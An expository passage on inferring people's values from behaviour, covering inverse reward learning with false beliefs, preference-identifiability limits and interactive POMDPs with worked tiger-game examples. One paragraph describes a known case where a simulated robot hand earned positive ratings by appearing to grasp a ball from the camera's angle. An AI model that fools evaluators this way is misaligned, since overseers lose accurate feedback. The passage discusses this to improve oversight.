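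Rane and colleagues tested this in small grid mazes with two goals, one of which was sometimes reachable only through gaps that a walker might not notice. In the hardest scenario, the walker preferred that goal but did not know about the gaps, and reached it in only one of three mazes. A model that inferred rewards alone gave a high probability to the walker preferring the other goal, while the joint model inferred the preference correctly. Of the 100 human participants, 70% also got it right, compared with 98% or more in the other scenarios. The joint model's estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, against 0.76 for the reward-only model. With only four scenarios, the reward-only model's failure in the hardest one is more informative than the difference between the correlations. The joint model also allowed for only one possible misunderstanding, and real people can misunderstand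 a situation in far more ways than an observer could list.

### Agents that are still learning

Bayesian IRL assumes a fixed policy, but an agent that is still learning does not have one. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022) infer such an agent's changing beliefs in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*. In a contextual bandit, an agent faces a series of choices, each with its own features, and learns from the results how much each feature matters. Its current choice does not affect which options it gets next. The observer sees the features and the choices, and tries to infer the agent's beliefs at every step.

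This differs from the food-truck case, where the student knows how rewarding each truck is and is unsure only about where the trucks are. The observer can reconstruct what the student saw, but it never sees how satisfied a learning agent was with each result, which is what the agent learns from. Hüyük and colleagues' first algorithm therefore starts with guesses for the missing rewards, computes what a Bayesian learner would have believed after each one, and checks whether those beliefs make the observed choices likely. It then revises the guesses and repeats. Their second algorithm assumes only that beliefs usually change gradually.

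They applied the second algorithm to US records of liver transplants from 1995 to 2020, treating the decision-makers as a single agent that matched each organ to a patient. The algorithm estimated how much weight this agent gave to eight features, such as age and blood test results. The weight on two of the tests, creatinine and INR, rose in the 2000s, fell somewhat towards the end of that decade and rose again from 2015. A severity score based largely on these two tests came into use in 2002, and exceptions to it became more common until an official cap limited them in 2015. The algorithm had no information about these events.

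The match shows that the method can detect when practice changed. It is weaker evidence that anyone's beliefs changed, since doctors who follow a new allocation rule may choose differently without learning anything about which patients benefit. Hüyük and colleagues similarly caution that the method describes how an agent is effectively behaving and does not identify its real intentions.

They could check accuracy only with simulated agents, whose beliefs they knew. For an agent that learned in a Bayesian way, the average error in the estimated beliefs was 0.14 with their first algorithm and 0.21 with ordinary Bayesian IRL. Splitting the history into five periods and running Bayesian IRL on each raised the error to 0.37, because each period had too little data and its estimates made no use of the other periods. For an agent that learned the truth all at once, the second algorithm had an error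 of 0.15. Ordinary Bayesian IRL had an error of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.24 from assuming that every feature mattered equally.

### Reading feedback through the evaluator's beliefs

Developers often train AI systems on human ratings of their behaviour. A rating is behaviour that reveals the evaluator's values, and it depends on what the evaluator thinks the system did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss a known case in which an AI was meant to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching on video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle the hand seemed to be holding it. Read literally, their feedback rewards putting the hand in front of the ball. If the observer knows that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, it can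 infer that they meant to reward grasping.

Lang and Forré describe each course of events $\xi$ by how strongly it has certain features, such as "the hand grasps the ball". If $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is the true strength of feature $\omega$ and $R_\omega$ is how much the evaluator values it, the true value of the events is $\sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi) R_\omega$. The evaluator sees only an observation $o$, such as a video, and forms a belief $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ about each feature. The feedback is then

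$$G(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega$$

If the observer knows $\epsilon$, each rating is an equation in the unknown values. Suppose an evaluator gives 5 to every video in which they believe the hand grasped and lifted the ball. The observer learns that the two features are worth 5 together, but not how much each is worth. If the evaluator gives 3 to a video in which they believe the hand grasped the ball without lifting it, then grasping is worth 3 and lifting is worth 2. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs, across all observations, cover the combinations of features that can occur in the environment. If every grasp ended in a lift, the observer would need only the total of 5.

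These results are theoretical. In practice, nobody has a complete list of the features an evaluator thinks in terms of, let alone an exact model of their beliefs. Lang and Forré therefore show that a richer model can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models but have not tested this.

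### Separating values from irrationality

All these methods assume that the agent acts more or less sensibly given its beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what an observer can infer without that assumption. They split an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. The observer knows the agent's whole policy and has to find the pair $(p, R)$ that produced it.

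Without further assumptions, every reward function $R$ is consistent with the observed policy, because some planner produces that policy from $R$. For example, a planner could ignore its input and always produce that policy. An observer that tries to act on the agent's behalf therefore has no guarantee of doing well. Whatever it does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function consistent with all the evidence.

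The snack example shows why more data would not help. Suppose the person saw X go into the left box and reaches left. With $\beta = 2$, someone who wants X does this with probability 0.88. If $\beta$ could be negative, so that people tended to choose what they wanted least, someone who wanted Y and had $\beta = -2$ would also reach left with probability 0.88. The two hypotheses give each choice the same probability in every other situation too, so an observer that starts by considering them equally likely will never favour one over the other, even if it knows exactly what the person believes.

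Armstrong and Mindermann give two arguments that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, does not help. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it.

Their first argument is that some absurd pairs are very simple. One is a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Another is a planner that takes the largest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. Given the policy, a very short program can build either pair, and no pair can be much simpler than the policy it produces. A realistic account of the person would also have to specify which parts of their behaviour are biases, so it should be longer.

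Critics reply that a human policy covers every situation a person could face, and the shortest way to write it down may be to describe what the person wants and how they think. In that case the realistic pair would be the simplest, and the absurd ones would take a few extra steps to derive from it. Defenders answer that a program could generate the same behaviour without labelling anything as a value or a bias, so adding the labels would still make it longer. The disagreement is hard to settle because no general procedure can find the length of the shortest program. That length also depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their conclusion fails in some contrived languages.

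This reply does not answer the second argument. If $R$ is what the person wants, a planner that pursues rewards, paired with $R$, produces exactly the same behaviour as the corresponding planner that avoids rewards, paired with $-R$. A program that minimises a quantity need be no longer than one that maximises it, so even if the realistic pair is very simple, its opposite is about as simple.

Another objection is that the argument proves too much, because simplicity may also fail to determine how to divide a description of the universe into laws and starting conditions, yet physicists still make predictions. The follow-up post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* accepts that two theories with identical predictions keep the same relative probability forever, and that either works for prediction. But an observer that wants to help has to choose between them, because it would bring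 the person snack X under one theory and snack Y under the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that it cannot get from observation. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share such assumptions. Each method described above has one built in. For example, requiring $\beta$ to be positive rules out people who systematically pursue what they do not want. With such assumptions, the observer can still infer values from behaviour, but wrong assumptions can lead to wrong conclusions.

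### When to attribute beliefs and goals at all

For some systems, searching for the right reward function may be misguided. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that keeps pressing one of two buttons and switches to the other whenever an outsider presses a third. The agent might value pressing the first button and suffer from the outsider's interference, or it might value doing what the outsider signals. Its program is a simple switching rule and contains no reward function.

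The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals "the intentional stance". *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) develops a mathematical version of this idea. A theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs attributes to it a definition of success and an environment that it supposedly believes it is in. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. This test does not depend on the real environment, so the attributed beliefs can be entirely false.

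They prove that every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial, as when success is certain whatever the system does. If the system behaves deterministically, there is also an attribution under which its behaviour is better than any alternative, because the system believes that any deviation would make success impossible. This applies to a thermostat as much as to a person, so the existence of a permissible attribution is no evidence that something is an agent.

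The framework also shows that beliefs and goals can be hard to separate even in a perfectly rational agent. Suppose an agent wants to succeed at least once. On its first step, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters a red room; otherwise it enters a blue one. The agent cannot tell which room it is in. In the red room, pressing button A gives it a second success, and in the blue room, pressing button B gives it its first. Although the agent is probably in the red room, it should press B because its choice matters only if it has not yet succeeded.

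A theorist can say that the agent updates its belief as if it knew it had not succeeded, and so is certain it is in the blue room. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering, because the attributed belief depends on the goal as well as the evidence. The theorist can also say that the agent is 90% sure it is in the red room but has a goal that only a first success can satisfy. Both descriptions fit everything the agent does. Value-laden filtering is always permissible for an agent with unlimited memory and computing power, but not always for a limited one. Some agents without memory do best by choosing at random, and no permissible attribution of beliefs to them uses value-laden filtering.

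McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot yet identify which permissible attributions are better, and that it leaves out Dennett's point that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. Usefulness offers a test, under which an attribution is warranted when it predicts behaviour in new situations more simply than a description of the mechanism would. Attributing the belief that any other action would be fatal predicts nothing unless the theorist already knows what the system will do. The claim that a student likes Mexican food best and has not seen behind the building is short, and it predicts what the student will do if the trucks move or a wall comes down.

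That test is enough for an observer that only wants to predict behaviour. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes prediction from working out someone's preferences in order to satisfy them. A planner that pursues $R$ and one that avoids $-R$ predict equally well in every new situation, so predictive success can justify treating someone as an agent, but it doesn't show which of the two reward functions to serve.

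## Interactive POMDPs, in which agents model each other's models

The student in the food-truck experiment had no reason to think about who was watching, but many agents have to think about each other. A driver who slows down at a junction may want to turn, or may expect another driver to pull out. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008) point out in *Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences* that such behaviour depends on an agent's own preferences and its beliefs about other agents, so an observer has to infer both.

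An interactive POMDP (I-POMDP) includes models of the other agents in the hidden state, along with facts about the physical world. Unlike in the methods described so far, those models can contain beliefs about the observer.

### The Recursive Modeling Method

Interactive POMDPs grew out of an earlier method for single decisions, which Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (1995) set out in *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling*. An agent starts with a table of what it would gain from each combination of its own action and the others' actions. To use the table, it must predict what the others will do, so it attributes a table to each of them, along with the models it thinks they have of everyone else.

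In their example, two robot vehicles survey a dangerous site. An observation from point P1 is worth 2, and one from P2, on higher ground, is worth 4. Both robots benefit from everything either observes, but travel reduces only the reward of the robot that makes the trip. Robot 1 loses 1 by going to P1 and 2 by going to P2, while robot 2 loses 2 by going to P1 and 1 by going to P2. The table shows what robot 1 gains.

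| Robot 1's choice | Robot 2 goes to P1 | Robot 2 goes to P2 | Robot 2 stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to P1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Go to P2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay put | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Trees stand between robot 2 and P2, and robot 1 believes there is only a 10% chance that robot 2 can see through them. Robot 1 doesn't know what robot 2 expects it to do, so it assumes that robot 2 considers each of robot 1's options equally likely. It solves robot 2's decision problem first. If robot 2 is unaware of P2, going to P1 is worth 0 to it and staying put is worth 1 on average, so it stays put. If it is aware of P2, going there is worth about 3.7, more than either alternative. Robot 1 therefore predicts that robot 2 will stay put with probability 0.9 and go to P2 with probability 0.1. Given this prediction, going to P1 is worth 1.4 to robot 1, going to P2 is worth 2 and staying put is worth 0.4, so robot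 1 goes to P2. It would have chosen P1 if it had believed that robot 2 had more than a 25% chance of seeing P2.

The method allows three kinds of model. An *intentional* model treats the other agent as rational, with preferences and beliefs. A *subintentional* model predicts behaviour without assuming rationality. For example, if a distant object might be a piece of furniture, the model predicts that it will stay where it is. A *no-information* model makes every action equally likely, and it ends the chain of models where the agent has no further knowledge.

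Gmytrasiewicz (2002), in *On Decision-Theoretic Approach to Game Theory*, tested the method on a simulated air-defence task. Two units with three interceptors each faced six missiles and had to avoid aiming at the same ones. Over 100 runs, pairs of units that modelled each other covered more missiles and left less expected damage than pairs of people, who did about as well as units that ignored their partners. The people were engineering students, and some picked the three leftmost or rightmost missiles. The comparison also favours the method because each unit correctly modelled its partner as maximising expected utility. The units knew their partners' preferences, so the result is about predicting actions, not inferring values.

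Gmytrasiewicz also sketched how to extend the method to a sequence of decisions, using Bayes' rule to revise the probability of each model after the other agent acts. Three years later, this sketch became a full theory, the I-POMDP.

### What the hidden state contains

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define the framework from the point of view of one agent, $i$, that interacts with another, $j$. Agent $i$'s hidden state is an *interactive state*, a pair $(s, m_j)$ of a physical state and a model of $j$. The transition probabilities, observation probabilities and rewards work as in a POMDP, except that they depend on both agents' actions.

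A model of $j$ has three parts: the history of what $j$ has observed, a function that turns any such history into probabilities for $j$'s next action, and a description of how the world supplies $j$ with observations. The function is fixed, but $j$'s behaviour can change as $j$'s history grows. Albrecht and Stone (2018) note in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* that many early methods for modelling other agents assumed fixed behaviour to keep the problem simple. Unlike ordinary Bayesian IRL, an I-POMDP can represent an agent that is still learning.

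In a subintentional model, the function can be anything computable. It may give each action a fixed probability, or it may be a small machine that switches between a few internal states. An intentional model instead derives $j$'s behaviour from what $j$ wants and believes. Game theorists call such a model a *type*, meaning everything private to an agent that determines its choices. A type consists of

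$$m_j = (b_j, F_j)$$

where $b_j$ is $j$'s belief state and $F_j$ is its *frame*. The frame contains everything else that determines the best action: the actions available to $j$, how it thinks the world works, how well it observes, its reward function, and how it weighs present against future rewards. The belief can stand in for $j$'s history because it is a sufficient statistic for a rational agent. The reward parameter $\theta$ of earlier methods is now one component of the frame, and $b_j$ may cover $j$'s own models of $i$ as well as the physical state.

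The tiger game shows the difference between subintentional and intentional models. Suppose $i$ hears that someone else is in the building. A subintentional model might have the intruder open each door with probability 0.1 at every step. An intentional model describes someone who wants the prize, fears the tiger and has heard certain growls. If $i$ has no idea what the intruder believes, and spreads its probability evenly over every belief from 0 to 1 that the tiger is on the left, the two models at first give the same prediction. With one step remaining, the intruder in the intentional model opens the right-hand door if that belief is above 0.9 and the left-hand door if it is below 0.1, so each door again has a 0.1 probability of being opened. The predictions differ once $i$ begins to learn what the intruder has probably heard.

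Two assumptions limit how the agents can affect and perceive each other. First, no agent's action directly changes another's model, so agent $i$ can change $j$'s beliefs only by doing something that $j$ observes. Second, no agent directly observes another's model, so $i$ has to infer $j$'s beliefs and preferences from their effects. Speech fits within these limits, and *How to Do Things with Words* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2020) extends the framework by treating communication as a kind of action. But the first assumption also keeps $j$'s frame constant throughout the interaction, so the framework can represent an advertisement that informs $j$ about a product but not one that changes what $j$ wants.

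### Updating a belief about a believer

When $i$ acts and then observes something, it has to revise its probability for every pair of a physical state and a model of $j$. Write $a$ for the two agents' actions together. If $j$'s model is intentional, the new belief is

$$b_i'(s', m_j') \propto \sum_{s,\,m_j} b_i(s, m_j) \sum_{a_j} P(a_j \mid m_j)\, T(s,a,s')\, O_i(s',a,o_i) \sum_{o_j} O_j(s',a,o_j)\, \tau(b_j,a_j,o_j,b_j')$$

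where the first sum covers only models $m_j$ with the same frame as $m_j'$.

The term $P(a_j \mid m_j)$ is the probability that $j$ takes action $a_j$ if model $m_j$ is correct. To compute it, $i$ solves $j$'s decision problem from $j$'s point of view, then assigns equal probability to each action that is best for $j$ and zero to the rest. Agent $i$ averages these probabilities over all the models it considers possible. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) uses the same averaging in its formal sketch of theory of mind. The term $T$ is the probability that the two agents' actions together move the world from $s$ to $s'$.

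The last sum accounts for how $j$'s belief changes. $O_j$ is the probability that $j$ receives the observation $o_j$, which $i$ does not see. The term $\tau$ is 1 if an agent with belief $b_j$ that did $a_j$ and observed $o_j$ would now hold the belief $b_j'$, and 0 otherwise. So $i$ carries out $j$'s belief update as part of its own. $O_i$ weights each possibility by how well it explains what $i$ observed.

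Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi work through these steps in a two-agent tiger game. Both agents can listen or open a door, and each hears growls that indicate the tiger's location with 85% accuracy. Each also hears creaks, which suggest that the other has opened a door. If either opens a door, the tiger moves at random. Neither agent's reward depends directly on what the other does.

Suppose $i$ knows that $j$ starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left, and $i$ listens. An agent with a belief of 0.5 will listen, so $i$ is certain that $j$ will listen. Agent $j$ will then hear a growl on the left or the right, and its belief will become 0.85 or 0.15. Which of these is more likely depends on where the tiger is. The third column below shows $i$'s predictions, and the fourth shows $i$'s belief after $i$ hears a growl on the left and no creak.

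| Tiger | $j$'s belief that the tiger is on the left | Predicted | After $i$ hears a growl on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.72 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.13 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.02 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.13 |

Agent $i$ is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, just as if it were alone. It is also about 75% sure that $j$ thinks so, although it has heard only silence from $j$. The growl that $i$ heard is evidence of the tiger's position, which affects what $j$ has heard.

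If both listen again and $i$ hears a second growl on the left, it can predict $j$'s next move much better. It now assigns probability 0.70 to $j$ having heard two growls on the left, 0.26 to one on each side, and 0.04 to two on the right. With one step left, $j$ would open the right-hand door in the first case, listen in the second, and open the left-hand door in the third. An agent that treated $j$ as constant noise would still expect it to open each door with probability 0.1.

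### What a creak reveals about values

In these examples, $i$ knows $j$'s whole frame and is unsure only of $j$'s beliefs. The definition also lets $i$ be unsure of the frame, including the reward function, and $i$ then infers $j$'s values by updating its beliefs. It does this without seeing $j$'s actions, which it also has to infer.

Suppose $j$ makes a single decision. It gains 10 from the prize and loses 1 by listening, but $i$ does not know how much $j$ loses by meeting the tiger. The loss may be 100, as in the original game, or 20, and $i$ considers the two types of $j$ equally likely. In the game's observation table, $i$ hears a creak from one door or the other with probability 0.95 if $j$ opens a door and 0.10 if $j$ listens.

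Let $p$ be $j$'s confidence in its best guess about the tiger's position. If the tiger would cost it $L$, opening the other door is worth $10p - L(1-p)$. This beats listening when

$$p > \frac{L-1}{L+10}$$

The threshold is 0.90 for the type that loses 100 and 0.63 for the type that loses 20. After one growl $j$ is 85% sure, so the first type listens and the second opens a door. If $i$ knows that $j$ has heard one growl and then hears a creak, its probability that $j$ loses only 20 becomes

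$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.10 \times 0.5} \approx 0.90$$

If $j$ has heard two growls on the same side, it is 97% sure the tiger is there. Either type would then open a door, so a creak is equally likely from both types and the probability of each type stays at 0.5. It also stays at 0.5 if $j$ has heard nothing, because both types would listen.

| What $i$ knows about $j$'s history | Probability that $j$ loses 20, after a creak | After silence |
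|---|---|---|
| No growls | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One growl | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Two growls on the same side | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One, or two on the same side, equally likely | 0.64 | 0.10 |

The same sound can be strong evidence about $j$'s values or no evidence at all, depending on $j$'s history. The last row covers the case where $i$ is unsure of that history. A creak is then weak evidence, since three of the four combinations of type and history lead $j$ to open a door. Silence is much stronger evidence, because $j$ listens in only one combination, when it is fearful and has heard only one growl.

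The numbers also depend on the assumption that $j$ never makes a mistake. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's update, the type that loses 100 has zero probability of opening a door after one growl. The posterior probability stays below 1 only because creaks are unreliable. If $i$ could see the door open, a single mistake by $j$ would permanently rule out the correct type. Replacing perfect rationality with the Boltzmann formula would keep some probability on that type.

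Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, made this substitution when they used a simplified I-POMDP to infer what people think of a robot. Someone who walks past a robot arm in a wide curve may expect it to swing out, or may be heading for something on the far side. In their model, the person's interactive state is the visible situation together with a subintentional model of the robot. The observer keeps a joint distribution over the person's goal $\phi$ and their model of the robot $m_R$:

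$$P(m_R, \phi \mid \text{history}) \propto P(m_R, \phi) \prod_t e^{Q_\phi(s_t,\, m_R,\, a_t)}$$

with the probabilities at each step scaled to sum to 1 over the person's possible actions. The value $Q_\phi$ is an average over what the person expects the robot to do. Summing the result over $m_R$ gives a belief about the goal that allows for the person's possible misunderstandings of the robot.

They tested it with 102 participants, who steered a character past a virtual robot to one of three goals on a grid. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for the participant's starting point or chased the participant. The participants' moves carried information about which robot they believed they were facing, though the inference was noisy. The researchers could check the inference because they had told participants how the robot would behave and made them answer a question about it before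 playing. They also assumed that participants' beliefs about the robot stayed fixed during a trial, which is less plausible for someone meeting a robot for the first time.

### Levels of nesting

If $j$'s belief covers models of $i$, and those models contain beliefs about $j$, the hidden state may be infinitely nested. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore define a version with a finite number of levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents' actions as noise, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical world and about level-0 models of the other agent. A level-2 agent has beliefs about the physical world and about models up to level 1, and so on. Subintentional models can appear at any level because they contain no beliefs.

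In the trace above, $i$ is at level 1. It thinks about what $j$ believes about the tiger, but assumes that $j$ does not think about $i$. To update its belief at level 2, $i$ would have to update $j$'s belief about $i$, and to do that it would have to update the belief about the tiger that $j$ attributes to $i$. This last step is an ordinary POMDP update, so the recursion stops there.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that $i$'s belief over interactive states is a sufficient statistic for its history. The formula for the new belief uses only the old belief, $i$'s last action and its new observation, so $i$ needs no earlier history once it has the old belief. This addresses a difficulty with the house-building assistant, whose users' actions depended on the history as well as on the goal. A belief over interactive states accounts for that dependence because each model of $j$ contains $j$'s history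 or the belief that results from it. As with a POMDP, the belief is a lossless summary only if the probabilities used to compute it are right, and these now include $i$'s assumptions about how $j$ thinks.

Modelling another agent's beliefs makes an agent's own belief larger. In the ordinary tiger game, one number describes the agent's belief. In the two-agent game, a level-1 belief needs a curve for each position of the tiger, showing how likely $j$ is to hold each belief between 0 and 1. At level 2, $i$ needs a distribution over such curves. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009) point out that these curves may take any number of parameters to describe, so there is no straightforward way to store a level-2 belief in a computer.

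If $i$ is limited to at most $M$ candidate models at each level, solving a level-$l$ problem means solving on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs, because each candidate has its own list of candidates. With ten candidates at each level, that is about ten POMDPs at level 1, a hundred at level 2 and a thousand at level 3. Solving a POMDP for a fixed number of steps is already PSPACE-hard, as is planning for a user with a hidden goal. For an unlimited number of steps, finding an exact solution is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can do it in every case.

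Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2006) reduced the number of models by grouping those that lead to the same behaviour, and showed on the two-agent tiger game that this can make an infinite set finite. With one step left, for example, all of $j$'s beliefs above 0.9 lead it to open the same door, so $i$ needs only the total probability of that group. This loses nothing if $i$ cares only about what $j$ will do, but a group may contain agents with different values. If $j$ decides only after two growls on the same side, the type that loses 100 and the type that loses 20 would behave identically and be grouped together. Suppose $i$ then has to choose for $j$ when the tiger is 80% likely to be on the left. Opening the right-hand door would be worth −12 to the first type and 4 to the second. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi let an agent's reward depend on the other's model, so their framework can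 describe an $i$ that wants to help $j$, but such an agent could not merge these two types.

### Planning with a model of the other agent

As in a POMDP, $i$ chooses an action by considering both the reward it expects now and the value of the belief states it may reach next. The value of each complete plan is linear in the belief, like $110p - 100$ in the tiger game, and the best achievable value at each belief is given by the highest of these lines. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that this also holds in finitely nested I-POMDPs.

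They also prove that value iteration converges. Value iteration starts with any estimate of what each belief state is worth and improves it by looking one step further ahead each time. Every round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor $\gamma$. To get within $\epsilon$ of the true values, it needs

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\log\big(R_{\max}/(\epsilon(1-\gamma))\big)}{\log(1/\gamma)} \right\rceil$$

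rounds, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and penalties of up to 100, 66 rounds are enough to bring the error below 1. The guarantee concerns the number of rounds. It does not make a round cheap, since each one requires solutions to all the nested models.

In the two-agent tiger game, a level-1 agent and an agent that treats $j$ as constant noise have the same expected reward with one step to go, because there is no time to use any further information about $j$. With two steps, the level-1 agent does better because it knows that $j$ will act differently on the last step than on the step before. With three steps, its advantage grows because it can also track $j$'s changing beliefs. After hearing a growl on the left and no creak, it assigns probability 0.97 to $j$ listening again, whereas the noise model keeps this at 0.8.

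Creaks also become useful. Suppose $i$ is fairly sure where the tiger is, then listens again and hears a creak. Agent $j$ has probably opened a door, so the tiger has probably moved and the growls $i$ heard earlier no longer indicate where it is. But $j$ must also start again, and will not open a door during the next two steps. Two growls from the same side are therefore enough for $i$ to act on, even if they contradict what it believed before the creak.

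These comparisons were calculated within the models, without having agents play against each other. They assume that $i$ is right about how $j$ thinks. The level-1 agent still expects less reward than an agent alone in the building, because modelling $j$ makes the disturbance more predictable but does not remove it.

### One agent's view instead of an equilibrium

Game theory usually analyses such situations from the outside, by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies for all the agents in which each is a best response to the others. An I-POMDP instead describes the problem from the point of view of one agent, which predicts what the others will do and then chooses its best response.

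This avoids having to choose among several equilibria. If both robots in the survey example know everything about the site, robot 1 going to P1 and robot 2 to P2 is one equilibrium, and the reverse is another. Equilibrium analysis alone cannot determine where robot 1 should go. The Recursive Modeling Method can, because robot 1 has a definite opinion about what robot 2 is likely to do. An equilibrium strategy also doesn't specify what to do if the other agent departs from the equilibrium, whereas an I-POMDP agent responds to whatever it expects the other agent to do.

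The framework also requires less agreement between the agents. When players have private information, game theorists often assume a common prior, meaning that all players start with the same probabilities for the possible types. They also often assume common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz cites a result by Halpern and Moses that agents cannot reach common knowledge in finite time if their messages may get lost, unless they are willing to assume more than they know. In an I-POMDP, $i$ and $j$ can start with contradictory beliefs and still update them and plan.

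*Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) describes a further alternative, the decentralised POMDP, which suits teams. Every agent receives the same reward, and solving the problem means finding a joint policy, one rule for each agent, that maximises the team's reward. In the team version of the tiger game, both agents receive the prize if either finds it. The agents may have seen different things, but a planner that solves the whole problem takes their shared reward as an input, so it doesn't have to infer their values from behaviour.

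A drawback of starting from one agent's view is that the agent can recognise only the kinds of mind it has models for. An agent at level $l$ models others only at lower levels, so it may misread one that reasons at level $l$ or higher.

In the two-robot example, robot 1 assumes that robot 2 has no idea what robot 1 will do. Suppose robot 2 does know about P2 and can work out that robot 1 will go there. Going there too would be worth 3 to robot 2, but staying put is worth 4. Robot 2 therefore stays put and benefits from robot 1's observation without travelling. Under robot 1's models, a robot that knew about P2 would certainly have gone there, so robot 1 wrongly becomes certain that robot 2 does not know about P2. If robot 1 had been unsure whether robot 2 cared about the view from P2, rather than whether it knew about P2, it would have drawn an equally confident and equally false conclusion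 about robot 2's values.

Robot 1 could avoid this mistake by adding another level to its models, but robot 2 could then do the same. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that an agent with no limit on the number of levels would have to model the other agent's model of it in full, which leads to the kind of self-reference behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem.

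## Where the recursion ends

When two agents each choose by predicting the other, the first agent's belief about the second must include the second's belief about the first, which includes the first's belief about the second, and so on without end. *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* describes the practical difficulty that two agents who act at the same time must each guess what the other will do before either can work out what is best. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that if both agents are computer programs and each predicts the other by running a copy of it, neither ever finishes.

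To infer an agent's values, an observer needs the probability of each action given each possible $\theta$. If the agent thinks about others, that probability depends on the whole chain of beliefs about beliefs, so the observer needs a way to handle the recursion. It can cut the chain at a fixed level, represent all of it at once, or work with a set of strategies that already contains the best response to any belief over the strategies in it.

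### Stopping at a naive agent

A finitely nested I-POMDP ends the recursion at level 0, with an agent that does not model others. Economists use a similar idea, called level-$k$ reasoning, in which a level-$k$ agent assumes that the other agent reasons at level $k-1$. The modeller has to decide how the level-0 agent behaves, and every higher level depends on that decision.

Suppose Ben is either looking for Anna or avoiding her. An observer who considers these equally likely sees him choose the café over the park. Success is worth 1 to Ben and failure 0, and he is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 2$. He reasons at level 1, so he expects Anna to behave like a naive agent who goes to the café with probability $q$. If he is looking for her, he goes to the café with probability $1/(1+e^{-2(2q-1)})$.

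| Chance that a naive Anna goes to the café | Ben goes there if looking for her | Ben goes there if avoiding her | Belief that he is looking for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The same action by Ben supports opposite conclusions about what he wants, depending only on what we assume about a naive version of Anna, who may be nothing like the real one. If the naive Anna picks at random, Ben's choice carries no information.

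Adding levels does not help. Suppose Anna wants to avoid Ben and thinks he is looking for her, and a naive version of either would go to the café. If Ben is looking for her and makes no mistakes, he goes to the café at level 1. At level 2, he expects her to have gone to the park to escape a naive Ben, so he goes there too. He chooses the park again at level 3, then the café at levels 4 and 5, and keeps switching every two levels forever. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that Vizzini faces the same puzzle in *The Princess Bride* when he tries to work out which of two cups his opponent has poisoned.

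If Anna and Ben both wanted to meet, the sequence would settle on whichever place the naive agents prefer. The starting assumption is harmless when one action is best whatever the other agent does, but then there is no need to model the other agent.

### Representing the whole hierarchy

In 1967 and 1968, the economist John Harsanyi showed how to describe an endless hierarchy of beliefs without writing out its layers. The modeller lists the possible types of each agent and gives each type a probability distribution over the state of the world and the other agent's types.

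In the two-agent tiger game, after each agent has heard one growl, two types per agent are enough, one that heard it on the left and one that heard it on the right. As worked out earlier, an agent that heard left believes with 85% probability that the tiger is on the left, and with about 75% probability that the other agent heard left too. The same numbers apply to the other agent's types, and every further layer of belief follows from them. An agent that heard left expects the other's belief that the tiger is on the left to average 0.67, and expects the other's estimate of its own belief to average 0.58.

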